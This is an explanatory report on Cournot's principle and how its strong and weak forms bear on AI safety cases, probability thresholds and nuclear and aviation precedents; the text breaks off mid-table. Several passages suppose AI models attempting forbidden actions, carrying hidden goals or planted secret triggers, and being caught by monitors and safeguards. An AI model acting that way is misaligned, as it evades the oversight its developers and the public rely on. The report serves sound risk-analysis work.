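# Strong and weak forms of Cournot's principle in safety cases for rare catastrophic AI failures

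## The two forms of the principle and what a safety case claims

Cournot's principle connects probability to the world through the rule that one expects events of very small probability not to happen. It is named after Antoine-Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist who published a treatise on probability in 1843. Suppose a developer wants to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the release will lead to a catastrophe. The developer must explain in writing why it is going ahead. May it write that the catastrophe will not happen, or only that catastrophes of this kind will be rare if developers make many such releases?

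Probability theory can turn the figure of 1 in 1,000 into other figures, but no theorem leads from a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to the conclusion that an event will or will not happen. Cournot's principle supplies that step, and its strong and weak forms give the developer different answers.

### From moral certainty to Cournot's principle

The idea is older than Cournot. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces it to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713. Bernoulli proved that in a long enough run of independent trials, the share of trials in which an event happens will very probably be close to the event's probability. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the chance that heads make up less than 48% or more than 52% of the tosses is below 1 in 10,000. Bernoulli wanted to use observed frequencies to estimate unknown probabilities,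 but the theorem establishes only a high probability that the two are close. He therefore treated a very high probability as "moral certainty", meaning certain enough to act on, and suggested that 999 in 1,000 would be sufficient.

By that standard the developer may be morally certain that its release will cause no catastrophe, since it puts the chance of a safe outcome at exactly 999 in 1,000. Later writers required a higher probability. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon put moral certainty at 9,999 in 10,000. He argued that it differs from physical certainty only in degree, and reserved physical certainty for things far more probable, such as the rising of the sun. The developer's estimated chance of catastrophe is ten times what Buffon's threshold for moral certainty allows.

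Cournot brought physics into the discussion with the example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip. This is mathematically possible, but its probability is vanishingly small, and Cournot called it physically impossible. He thought the same of a long series of trials in which an event's frequency strays far from its probability. He then claimed that only this principle about vanishingly small probabilities connects probability theory to the world. *Ars Conjectandi* contains the principle but not the claim about its importance. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) says Cournot was apparently the first to state the claim openly.

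The argument for the larger claim is that experience can contradict a probability only when the probability is very small. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, neither rain nor a dry day would prove the forecast wrong. We have grounds to give up a theory only when it gives an event a tiny probability and the event then happens. The French mathematician Paul Lévy made this point in the 1920s. He argued that the notion of equally likely cases is enough for the mathematics, but that probabilities remain merely subjective until one adds the notion of a very unlikely event.

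Lévy's teacher Jacques Hadamard had also noticed that people can often recognize very unlikely events without measuring their probabilities well. If somebody throws out a cup of sand, some grains may be more likely than others to reach the ground first. Nobody knows by how much, but it hardly matters, because the chance for any particular grain is negligible.

By 1901 statisticians commonly accepted that anyone who applies probability theory must first decide what counts as practical certainty, meaning a probability so close to 1 that one acts as if the event were sure. The best-known scale is from the French mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1939 called a probability of 10^-6 negligible at the human scale, 10^-15 at the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 at the cosmic scale. A run of a hundred heads, which d'Alembert had declared physically impossible in the 1760s, has a probability of about 10^-30,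 so it would be negligible at Borel's terrestrial scale but not at the cosmic scale. The developer's 1 in 1,000 is a thousand times larger than Borel's threshold for the human scale.

These levels are conventions, not calculated values, and Bernoulli's level and Borel's most lenient one differ by a factor of a thousand. This rarely causes trouble in physics. In the 1870s, Ludwig Boltzmann explained why heat does not flow back the way it came by showing that the probability of such a reversal is vanishingly small, below any level anyone has proposed. But when an event's probability is around 1 in 1,000, whether it counts as practically impossible depends on the convention chosen.

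The principle got its current name only in 1949, when the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proposed "Cournot's principle". The Petersburg statistician Aleksandr Chuprov had called it "Cournot's lemma", and his student Oskar Anderson had called it "Cournot's bridge". Fréchet wanted to keep the word "lemma" for purely mathematical results.

### Strong and weak

Fréchet also saw that people had been using the principle in two senses.

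- **Strong form:** an event of very small probability, singled out before a single trial, will not happen on that trial.
- **Weak form:** an event of very small probability will happen very rarely in repeated trials.

Lévy, Borel and the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov adopted the strong form, while Chuprov and Fréchet preferred the weak one. The strong form yields a prediction about a particular trial, whereas the weak form yields one only about a collection of trials. If the improbable event happens on the next trial, a believer in the strong form must conclude that something was wrong with the probability, but a believer in the weak form can call it one of the rare cases.

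Together with the strong form, Bernoulli's theorem implies that the frequency in a particular long series will be close to the probability, whereas with the weak form it implies only that the frequency will usually be close. Shafer regards this more modest conclusion as the weak point of Fréchet's position, because anyone who relies on a single observed frequency has already assumed more.

The words "singled out before" in the strong form are essential. Ghazi-Tabatabai and Wallden (2009), in *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation*, a paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics, show what goes wrong without them. They formulate a "Literal Strong Cournot", on which events below some fixed probability simply do not occur, and apply it to a fair coin with the cut-off at 1 in 1,000. Nine tosses cause no difficulty, since each possible sequence of heads and tails has a probability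 of 1 in 512. With ten tosses each sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the rule excludes them all, although one of them is bound to come up. (The lottery paradox, in which every ticket is almost sure to lose and yet one wins, has the same root.)

A workable version must therefore restrict both the events and the trials. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) does this by pairing a trial with one "focal event", which must be fixed before the trial. Naming too many improbable events may make at least one of them likely to happen in a single trial, and repeating the trial too many times makes even a single named event likely to happen eventually.

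Kolmogorov had given both restrictions their place in 1933, in the *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, the short monograph that contains the modern axioms of probability. Two of its pages concern the relation of the axioms to experience, and Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, translate them in full. Kolmogorov begins with a set of conditions that one can repeat without limit, such as those for tossing a coin, and with an event that may or may not occur each time. He then states two rules:

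| | Number of trials | What one can be practically certain of |
|---|---|---|
| Principle A | A large number, n, in which the event occurs m times | The ratio m/n differs only slightly from the event's probability |
| Principle B | One | The event does not occur, provided its probability is very small |

Principle B is the strong form. Principle A concerns frequency, and for an event of very small probability it entails the weak form, that the event will occur in only a tiny share of a long series of trials. Kolmogorov kept both principles and added two remarks on how they fit together.

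In one remark, Kolmogorov considers joint claims. If two statements are each practically certain, it is also practically certain that both are true, though slightly less so. But when there are very many statements, the practical certainty of each implies nothing about whether all of them are true. In the other remark, he considers an event of probability zero. Principle B implies that such an event is practically impossible on a single trial. It may still occur in a long series of trials, and Principle A rules out only its occurring often. Kolmogorov's classic wording of the strong form therefore applies only to a single trial.

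Borel and Lévy taught that Principle A follows from Principle B by Bernoulli's theorem, since a whole series of trials can be regarded as one big trial in which a badly wrong frequency is an improbable event. Shafer and Vovk point out that this derivation also assumes that the probabilities remain trustworthy when multiplied over the whole series. A model may describe one toss well and ten thousand tosses less well, for example because the tosses are slightly dependent. Shafer and Vovk suggest that this may justify Kolmogorov in stating Principle A separately. Ghazi-Tabatabai and Wallden use the same freedom of description, treating a single trial as a series of length one and a series of n trials as a single trial with longer outcomes. Which form of the principle applies therefore depends partly on what one counts as a trial.

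Some writers doubted the principle. The English logician John Venn listed among common mistakes the belief that a very unlikely event will not happen. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries held that Bernoulli's theorem shows a large deviation to be as unlikely as certain other unlikely events, but does not show what will actually happen. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, remark that the dispute between Cournot and von Kries can be seen as a quibble about words, since both would proceed as if the event were not going to happen. That is a fair description for a frequency in a long series of coin tosses, but much less so for a catastrophe. People who think a catastrophe is merely very unlikely may still buy insurance, draw up an emergency plan or decide against the venture, which they would have no reason to do if they thought it would not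 happen.

### What a safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including car-making and healthcare, have since adopted them. An engineer who argues that a reactor is acceptably safe is not claiming that it will never fail.

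Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to catastrophic risks from AI in *Safety Cases*, and much of the later work builds on theirs. They define a safety case as a rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting. More precisely, the estimated probability that the systems cause one during the deployment window must be below an acceptable threshold (the paper's example is 0.1%). The deployment window is the stated period the safety case covers, and extending it requires a fresh assessment. A catastrophe is large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

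The 0.1% limit therefore applies to everything the developer deploys over the whole window. A single answer from the model, or a single running copy of it, would have to meet a much lower limit.

This 0.1% is an acceptance threshold, the highest probability of a stated harm at which a deployment may go ahead. A developer that meets it has not claimed that the harm will not happen. To claim that the catastrophe is excluded, the developer would also need an exclusion threshold, a probability below which it treats a failure as something that will not happen, and a reason to set that threshold as high as 0.1%. Bernoulli's 999 in 1,000 would just about justify setting it there, but Buffon's and Borel's levels are too low to do so.

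It is easy to move from accepting to excluding without noticing. Clymer and colleagues divide the work on a safety case into six stages. In the second, the developer breaks down the claim that its systems "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete outcomes, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the developer's server. The rest of the safety case is meant to argue that these outcomes "will not occur". By the fifth stage, the developer has to argue only that each part of the system has an acceptably low probability of causing such an outcome. Given the paper's definition, "will not occur" is most likely shorthand for "is unlikely enough". But an official who reads only the headline claim will take it as a prediction that this release won't cause a catastrophe, while the evidence supports the claim that the probability of one is below a threshold.

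Acceptance thresholds also vary with the severity of the harm, whereas exclusion thresholds in the tradition from Bernoulli to Borel do not obviously do so. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes and point to aviation, where a risk matrix combines five levels of likelihood with five of severity. The least severe outcome they imagine for AI is ten to a hundred deaths and the most severe is the total disempowerment of humanity, for which they want a much lower threshold. Neither form of Cournot's principle refers to how bad the improbable event would be.

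Feakins and colleagues object to the emphasis on a deployment window. In safety engineering, their field, a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until its retirement. An aircraft engine counts as safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its design, and crash-free tests are only one part of the argument. They find that AI safety cases tend to infer safety from the developer having found nothing wrong by the time of release. If they are right, the 0.1% rests on narrower evidence than the same figure would in aerospace. Their objection concerns the evidence for the probability and doesn't address what one may conclude from it.

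Clymer and colleagues do not describe their threshold in terms of Cournot's principle, and searches have found no AI safety case or framework that names it. Applying the strong and weak forms to such documents is this report's own interpretation.

### A shared example

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare what the two forms permit. A model answers 1 billion queries a day during a 90-day deployment, or 9 × 10^10 queries in total. It is one of 500 comparable releases from five developers, each of which releases ten models a year for ten years.

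Let p be the per-query failure probability, the chance that one use of the model produces the catastrophic failure. One query then passes without failure with probability 1 - p. If the queries are independent and all carry the same p, the probability that N of them pass without failure is (1 - p) multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one failure in N trials is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^N

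and as long as the product Np is much smaller than 1, this is very nearly Np itself. For the 9 × 10^10 queries of the window it gives the following:

| Per-query failure probability | Expected number of failures in the window | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 90,000 | practically 1 |
| 10^-10 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 10^-12 | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| 1.1 × 10^-14 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1.1 × 10^-17 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

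The top row uses Borel's human-scale level, a probability he thought a person could neglect on a single occasion. At that rate, the model fails about a thousand times a day. To meet the example threshold of Clymer and colleagues, it can fail at most about once in 90 trillion queries. Reducing the probability of a failure over the whole window to Borel's 10^-6 would require the model to be a further thousand times more reliable.

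The same formula applies to releases as well as queries. If each of the 500 releases has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the ten years is 1 - 0.999^500, or about 39%. This illustrates Kolmogorov's remark about joint claims. A developer's statement that a given release will be safe has a 99.9% probability of being true, but the probability that all 500 such statements are true is only about 61%.

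Both calculations assume that queries fail independently. But copies of one model share its defects, so a fault that makes the failure possible is present in all 9 × 10^10 queries or in none. The formula can then be badly wrong in either direction, depending on how one arrived at p.

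## The strong form: a sufficiently improbable failure may be treated as excluded

Under the strong form, a developer whose estimate is below the exclusion threshold may proceed as if this release will not cause the catastrophe. The argument for this is that an official who approves or refuses a release is deciding about that release only. Even if she is told that catastrophes are rare among comparable releases, she still needs some expectation about this one to decide whether to allow it, delay it or pay for an emergency team. The weak form describes all 500 releases in the shared example, not hers in particular.

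### The single case

A defender of the weak form could try to avoid statements about single cases altogether. Shafer and Vovk give a reason to think that nobody who learns from data can do so. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a safety filter lets harmful requests through. It sends the filter 10,000 harmful test requests, 100 get through, and it concludes that the filter misses about 1%. The reasoning behind that conclusion has four steps:

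1. By Bernoulli's theorem, the share of misses in a long test will very probably be close to the true miss rate. If the true rate were 2%, for example, the chance of 100 misses or fewer would be below 1 in a trillion.
2. With the weak form, the developer can infer that among many such tests, very few would be misleading.
3. But the developer has only one test result. To conclude anything about its own filter, it must assume that this test is not one of the misleading ones.
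4. That assumption is an instance of the strong form, since it amounts to saying that an event of very small probability did not happen on a particular trial.

More testing doesn't remove the assumption. A hundred tests together make one longer test, and the developer must again assume that it is not misleading.

Kolmogorov thought the third step reasonable only if we have some reason to believe that the particular case has no features that set it apart from the other possible cases. If the developer's staff wrote unusually clumsy harmful requests, the test has such a feature, and the 1% may be far too low for real users. The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises tried to make the absence of such features precise with rules for selecting trials from an infinite sequence, but Kolmogorov did not consider principles about infinite sequences relevant to applications. Shafer concludes that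 we need a principle for a single trial, namely Cournot's principle.

*Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* tries to reverse the order and derive the single case from the long run, using a procedure to define practical certainty. We select an event, run a long sequence of trials, and call the event practically certain if its frequency is very close to 1. The paper then presents it as a natural consequence that the event will almost certainly occur on any one trial. It concedes that the procedure will sometimes give the wrong result, so anyone who relies on the procedure must still assume that it has not done so this time. The procedure is also unavailable for a model release, because nobody can release the same model thousands of times to find out how often a catastrophe follows.

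The argument is convincing against anyone who relies on test results and also rejects every statement about a single case. But it doesn't establish where the exclusion threshold should be. The developer in the example dismissed a possibility with a probability below 1 in a trillion, which doesn't commit the developer to dismissing a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Rejecting an estimate after one failure

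The strong form also makes a small probability testable. Suppose the developer announces before the release that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and that it considers this low enough to exclude. If the catastrophe then happens, the developer has to give up the estimate. Shafer and Vovk point out that this requires no further principle. If a probability has empirical meaning because certain improbable events do not happen, the occurrence of such an event counts directly against the probability.

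This test works badly if the threshold is too high for the number of claims. Each of the 500 safety cases in the shared example specifies its release in advance, so under the strong form we would reject the estimate for any release that failed. Even if all 500 estimates were exactly right, there would be a 39% chance of at least one failure, and so of rejecting at least one correct estimate. If the estimates and the threshold were both at Borel's 10^-6, the chance would be only 0.05%.

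In an article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Shafer admits that events of small probability "happen all the time" and proposes using imaginary bets to constrain the principle. A critic accepts a forecaster's probabilities as betting odds and places a bet before seeing the outcome. The factor by which she multiplies her stake is her betting score, and a large score discredits the forecaster. At the developer's own odds, one unit staked on a catastrophe would return 1,000 if it occurred. Shafer says that how large a score must be to discredit someone depends partly on the reputation of the players, and he gives no threshold.

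Most forecasts can be improved when events show they are wrong, as a weather service can do with its rain forecasts. But when a safety case excludes a catastrophe, the decisive evidence against that exclusion is the catastrophe itself. By then the harm from relying on the estimate has already occurred, and in the most extreme cases nobody would be left to revise it.

A safe outcome provides very little evidence for the estimate. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, as estimated, the deployment window will pass safely with a probability of 99.9%. If the developer has underestimated the chance by a factor of a hundred, the window will still pass safely with a probability of 90%.

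Near misses can partly replace catastrophes as a test of the estimate. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model attempts a certain forbidden action during the window at 1 in 100, and the chance that the safeguards then fail to stop it at 1 in 10. Together these give the estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a catastrophe. An attempt that the safeguards stop causes no catastrophe, but it is an improbable event that the developer named in advance. A critic who had bet on an attempt would have multiplied her stake by 100. If she then bet her winnings on an attempt in the next window, at the same odds, and won again, she would have 10,000 times her original stake. The developer would then have good reason to abandon its estimate before any catastrophe occurred.

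Two attempts can discredit the figure of 1 in 100, but they are weak evidence of whether the safeguards stop nine attempts out of ten. People can also observe near misses only on routes to catastrophe that they have thought to monitor.

Shafer's version of Cournot's principle is more cautious than the traditional one. It allows us to predict that a forecaster who has withstood certain betting strategies in the past will withstand a similar strategy in the future. By this standard, a very small probability is not enough to exclude a failure, because the forecaster also needs a record of withstanding such strategies. A developer could build this record by publishing forecasts of minor failures and near misses and letting others test them. Whether success with these forecasts carries over to catastrophes depends on how similar catastrophes are to the smaller events, which is hard to judge when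 no catastrophe has happened.

### What nuclear regulators exclude

Defenders of the strong form can also point out that regulators already exclude some improbable accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this "practical elimination". Its design standard SSR-2/1 requires designers of new nuclear power plants to practically eliminate any chain of events that could lead to an early or large release of radioactive material. A release is early if it would probably outpace protective measures such as evacuation, and large if measures limited in time and area would not be enough against it. The IAEA's safety guide SSG-88 (2024) explains how designers can show that they have met the requirement.

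The designer should preferably show that the chain of events is physically impossible. In a pressurized heavy-water reactor, for instance, overheated fuel would make the pressure tubes fail quickly. The pressure would drop before much of the core had melted, so the reactor could not eject molten fuel at high pressure. The demonstration must rest on the laws of nature and may not depend on active components or operator actions. The IAEA accepts that such a demonstration is achievable only in very specific cases.

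Otherwise the designer must show, "with a high level of confidence", that the chain of events is extremely unlikely. For example, no safety system could cope with the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, so its likelihood must be low enough to exclude it from consideration. To show this, engineers must choose suitable materials, make the metal as free of defects as possible, understand how any remaining defects would grow, and inspect the vessel throughout its life.

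This second route resembles the strong form, but a small probability alone is not enough. The guide gives no general figure for "extremely unlikely". A designer that meets a probability target must still do further engineering analysis and consider any other reasonable safety measures. If the designer or the regulator has set a target for the frequency of releases, the combined frequency of all accident sequences must stay within it. This addresses Kolmogorov's problem of joint claims, because a designer cannot meet the target by dividing one danger into many small ones.

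Even when engineers judge that a design has practically eliminated a large release, the IAEA requires measures to limit the consequences of severe accidents, as well as emergency preparedness. The authorities still prepare for the possibility that the engineers are wrong. A developer that cited this precedent for excluding an AI catastrophe would therefore have to keep its own emergency plans.

The US Department of Energy must assess whether Yucca Mountain, a proposed underground repository for nuclear waste in Nevada, would meet radiation standards over very long periods. Under *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, these assessments "shall not include consideration of" events with an estimated chance below 1 in 100 million per year. The exclusion is compulsory and applies however much radiation the event would release. A parallel standard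 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), issued by the Environmental Protection Agency, sets the same limit and requires the department to consider including more likely events.

An older version of *Limits on performance assessments*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), expressed the limit as 1 chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. This is the same limit as an annual chance of 1 in 100 million, and 1 in 10,000 is also Buffon's level of moral certainty. The later version also requires the department to consider what happens after the first 10,000 years, up to the end of the "period of geologic stability", a million years after disposal. Over a million years, an annual chance of 1 in 100 million adds up to about 1%.

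The department cannot use the probability limit to ignore whatever is hard to model. For the later period it must assess earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and the corrosion of the engineered barriers. The limit still applies to earthquake and volcanic scenarios, but only after the department has examined them.

The rule is good evidence that a regulator can work with a fixed exclusion threshold, but weaker evidence that the regulator thinks the excluded events will not happen. When the department assesses groundwater protection and human intrusion into the repository, it must also leave out events with a chance of up to 1 in 100,000 per year. Such an event could have an almost 10% chance of happening over 10,000 years, which nobody in the tradition from Bernoulli to Borel would call negligible. This exclusion limits what the assessment covers and does not predict that the events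 will not happen.

The section also places no limit on the combined probability of everything it excludes, whereas the IAEA's guide is stricter on this point. The section would exclude a thousand independent events, each with a chance just under 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, although the chance that at least one of them happens is about 9.5%.

Neither precedent comes close to supporting a 0.1% exclusion threshold for a catastrophe. A 0.1% chance per 90-day window is about 0.4% per year, roughly 400,000 times the Yucca Mountain limit.

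### A model that is probably free of the fault

The shared example seemed to leave little room for the strong form because it treated each of the 9 × 10^10 queries in a window as a separate chance of failure. On that assumption, the per-query failure probability must be about 10^-14 to keep the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%. Engineers who work on critical software sometimes try instead to show that the system probably does not contain the fault that would make the failure possible.

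Let q be the probability that the model has the fault, and let p now be the chance that a single use produces the failure if the fault is present. There are two cases:

- With probability 1 - q the model has no fault, and the failure cannot occur in any number of uses.
- With probability q the model has the fault. If uses of the faulty model fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 - (1 - p)^n.

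The overall chance of failure is therefore

q × [1 - (1 - p)^n]

The expression in brackets is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the overall chance cannot exceed q. This bound holds for any value of p and any number of uses. It also holds when the uses are not independent, because the chance of at least one failure in a faulty model is still no more than 1.

The table below gives the results for q = 10^-3 and the 9 × 10^10 queries of the shared example. The last column uses the average failure probability per query, q × p, and wrongly treats the queries as independent.

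| p, if the fault is present | Chance of failure in a faulty model | Overall chance of failure | Chance if queries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | practically 1 | 0.1% | practically 1 |
| 10^-10 | 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10^-12 | 8.6% | 0.0086% | 0.009% |

In the top row, the average failure rate is 10^-9 per query, which gives 90 expected failures in the window. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is faulty, in which case it fails about 90,000 times. Otherwise it never fails. The formula for independent queries applies the average rate in both cases, so it puts the probability of a catastrophe at nearly 1, when the actual probability is 0.1%.

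This argument suits the strong form because it involves only one trial. Once the developer has finished the model, the fault is either present or absent, and answering more queries does not give it another chance to arise. If q is below the exclusion threshold, the developer may treat the model as free of the fault and so conclude that the failure won't occur in a billion queries or a trillion. Applying the strong form separately to each query would be subject to Kolmogorov's warning about very many practically certain statements.

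The bound covers one model. A retrained version may contain a fault that the old one lacked, and each of the 500 releases in the example has its own q.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider safety systems, such as those that shut down a reactor, in which a complex channel has a simple backup. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to have real hope that it contains no faults. The paper shows that the chance of both channels failing on a given demand is at most the chance that the complex one fails, multiplied by the probability that the simple one contains a fault. If these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 10 million. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, 2013) combines the probability that software is free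 of faults with evidence from its operation to obtain conservative predictions.

The most familiar AI argument of this kind is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. If a model lacks the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon, and cannot work it out, then a billion requests for help are no more dangerous than one. The capability corresponds to the fault, since all copies of the model either have it or lack it. The same structure applies to claims that a model has no hidden goal, that nobody planted a secret trigger in it during training, or that a simple program for shutting it down contains no error.

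Arguments about how often a safeguard works are different. If a model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, or a monitor catches 99.9% of dangerous answers, each new request is another chance for the safeguard to fail. The risk therefore grows with use, and the developer has no bound on it that is independent of n. The IAEA draws a similar distinction when it forbids designers to base a claim of physical impossibility on active components or human operators. By analogy, a developer that relies on monitors and staff to stop a capable model could at most argue that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

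An inability argument depends on its definition of the fault. A model that cannot complete a task on its own may manage it with better instructions, additional tools or further training by a user. A developer that tested only the bare model may therefore have ruled out only one of the routes to the catastrophe. If the other routes have a combined probability of r, the bound rises from q to q + r, and r may grow with every query. To keep the bound at q, the developer must define the fault so that every route within the scope of the safety case requires it.

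The mathematics replaces the need to prove a bound on p with the need to prove one on q. Showing that q is as low as 1 in 1,000 is difficult, but one could conceivably argue it for a particular model, whereas ordinary testing falls far short of establishing a figure of 10^-14 per query.

### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Suppose the exclusion threshold is 1 in 1,000. A developer that estimates the probability of catastrophe at 0.9 in 1,000 may treat it as excluded, but one that estimates 1.1 in 1,000 may not. The conclusion changes abruptly at the threshold although the risk does not, and neither developer can know its probability precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on.

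Some critics reject any threshold above zero. Shafer and Vovk cite the mathematician Emanuel Czuber, author of a 1903 German textbook, who rejected moral certainty, and with it the views of Bernoulli and Buffon, because an event of even the smallest probability can still happen. Mathematicians writing in German nevertheless accepted probability zero as a sign of impossibility. Borel and his French colleagues did not distinguish sharply between zero and very small probabilities, since they regarded a vanishingly small probability as an idealized version of a very small one. Zero would be the least arbitrary threshold, but it would be useless in a safety case because no developer can honestly claim a probability of zero for a complicated system.

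The usual reply is that the threshold is a convention, which can be useful without marking a natural boundary as long as it is fixed in advance. A developer that chooses its threshold after calculating its estimate can always choose one that lets it pass. If a regulator has already published the threshold, the developer can't do this, and everybody can check whether it has met the standard. The Yucca Mountain limits work this way. The NRC adopted the regulation *Specification of a Probability for Unlikely Features, Events and Processes* (2002) to give the vague word "unlikely" a numerical definition.

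The NRC has recently proposed to go further in this direction. In 2025 President Trump ordered it to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that reactor safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The resulting proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would have applicants sort the events that could start an accident into categories, partly by frequency. Applicants now use a list drawn up for large water-cooled reactors, which can fit newer designs poorly. The NRC expects the change to make its reviews clearer and more consistent. The numerical thresholds would go into guidance, so an applicant could justify a different approach without asking for an exemption.

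A threshold fixed in advance stops an applicant from adjusting the standard to its own case, but a government can still set the standard too loosely for everyone. The NRC's proposal illustrates this danger. The NRC says the change could exclude some events as not credible, and presents it as a way to reduce unnecessary conservatism. Events that existing regulations specifically address, such as a complete loss of alternating-current power, would still be considered.

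*Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* defends thresholds on mathematical grounds. The paper accepts that "close to 1" is unavoidably vague, but notes that a probability below 2/3 is certainly not close to 1 and one above 1 - 10^-30 certainly is. It then proves that at most one assignment of probabilities can fit a given experiment. The proof works despite the vagueness because it does not depend on the exact threshold for practical certainty, but the developer's decision to treat a failure as excluded does depend on that threshold.

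The charge of arbitrariness does not defeat the strong form, since any rule with a numerical limit is open to it, including an acceptance threshold. But to write "this release will not cause a catastrophe" based on a 0.1% estimate, the developer still needs someone with the authority to have set the threshold at 0.1% beforehand, and a reason for choosing a level so much more lenient than the one for nuclear waste.

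## The weak form: the failure is only rare across many deployments

Someone who accepts only the weak form would remove the sentence "this release will not cause a catastrophe" from the safety case, regardless of the threshold or who set it. The developer could instead write that if the industry made many releases like this one, very few would end in catastrophe. An official would want a stronger claim, but defenders of the weak form think a small probability doesn't support one.

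### A claim about frequency

Their reason is that improbable things do happen. Venn made this point when he warned against assuming "that a very unlikely thing will not happen at all". British writers of his time debated whether a pair of dice could come up sixes a thousand times running, or whether somebody could produce Shakespeare's plays by drawing letters from a bag. As Shafer recounts, they settled such puzzles by reminding readers that rare events are still possible. Venn could take this position easily because he defined probability as a frequency. On his definition, "1 in 1,000" already describes a series of trials, so it needs no further principle to connect it to the world.

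Chuprov and Fréchet thought a principle was necessary, but they chose a modest one. The Italian mathematician Guido Castelnuovo worked out its consequences in a 1919 textbook. Under his "empirical law of chance", when trials are repeated many times under identical conditions, the frequency of each possible event approaches its probability, usually more closely as the trials go on. Castelnuovo showed that this law follows from the weak form and Bernoulli's theorem, and that it contains the weak form as a special case. He preferred to teach the general law first because most people already think of probability as frequency. Fréchet and Maurice Halbwachs followed him in their own 1924 textbook, and Fréchet came to regard a probability as a physical constant measured by counting.

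The shared example shows why this modesty is appealing. If the developers of all 500 releases write "will not", a single catastrophe makes one of them wrong, but it makes none of them wrong if they write "rarely".

### A budget for 500 releases

The weak form concerns the whole series of releases, over which the developer's 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per release looks much less reassuring. With 500 releases in ten years, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.5. The table shows how the risk to the series depends on the chance per release, assuming the releases are independent.

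| Chance of catastrophe per release | Expected catastrophes in 500 releases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10^-3 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10^-4 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 2 × 10^-5 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10^-6 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

To keep the chance of any catastrophe in the series below 1%, each release's chance must stay near 2 × 10^-5, or 1 in 50,000. That is fifty times stricter than the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. The limit works whether or not the failures are independent, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, and 500 releases at 2 × 10^-5 each add up to 1%.

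The 1% is then a limit on all 500 releases together, and no developer can enforce it alone. If each of the five developers keeps its own 100 releases below 1%, it can allow a chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 10,000 per release, but the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the industry is then 4.9%. A single release with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe would reach the limit by itself, and the other four developers could not tell this from their own safety cases.

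Somebody would therefore have to set the total, estimate how many releases to expect, give each one a share and refuse further releases once the budget was used up. The estimate matters because 1,000 releases across the industry, at a risk of 2 × 10^-5 each, would carry about a 2% chance of a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues apply their threshold to one deployment at a time and do not add up the risks of successive deployments. They suggest that a regulator or an industry committee might assess the safety cases, and such a body could also track the total risk. But it would need authority over all five developers, and a national regulator might cover only some of them.

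### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation regulators had to divide up a budget of this kind in the 1960s, when British authorities were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses the figure that came out of this work. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to show that an airplane's systems are safe, the British regulator reasoned as follows:

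1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6.
2. Faulty systems caused roughly 10% of them, so a new design should have fewer than one such accident per ten million hours, a rate of 10^-7.
3. An airplane has no more than about 100 "failure conditions" that would be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls. Each may therefore use a hundredth of the total, which is 10^-9 per flight hour.

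The first two steps rest on rough estimates from experience, but the third is an assumption. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from the Joint Aviation Authorities of Europe, says that regulators chose the number 100 "arbitrarily". They did so because otherwise nobody could tell whether a design met the total until engineers had analysed all its systems together, which the British regulator had found impractical. With a fixed share, an engineer can work on one failure condition without knowing the probabilities of the others. But if the airplane has 300 such conditions and all of them only just meet the limit, the total is three times what the regulator intended.

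The FAA also pairs probability terms with numerical ranges. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a binding FAA rule, added definitions of the terms to the agency's regulations. The numerical ranges appear in the non-binding guidance.

| Term | What the FAA expects | Probability per flight hour, roughly | Worst effect it allows |
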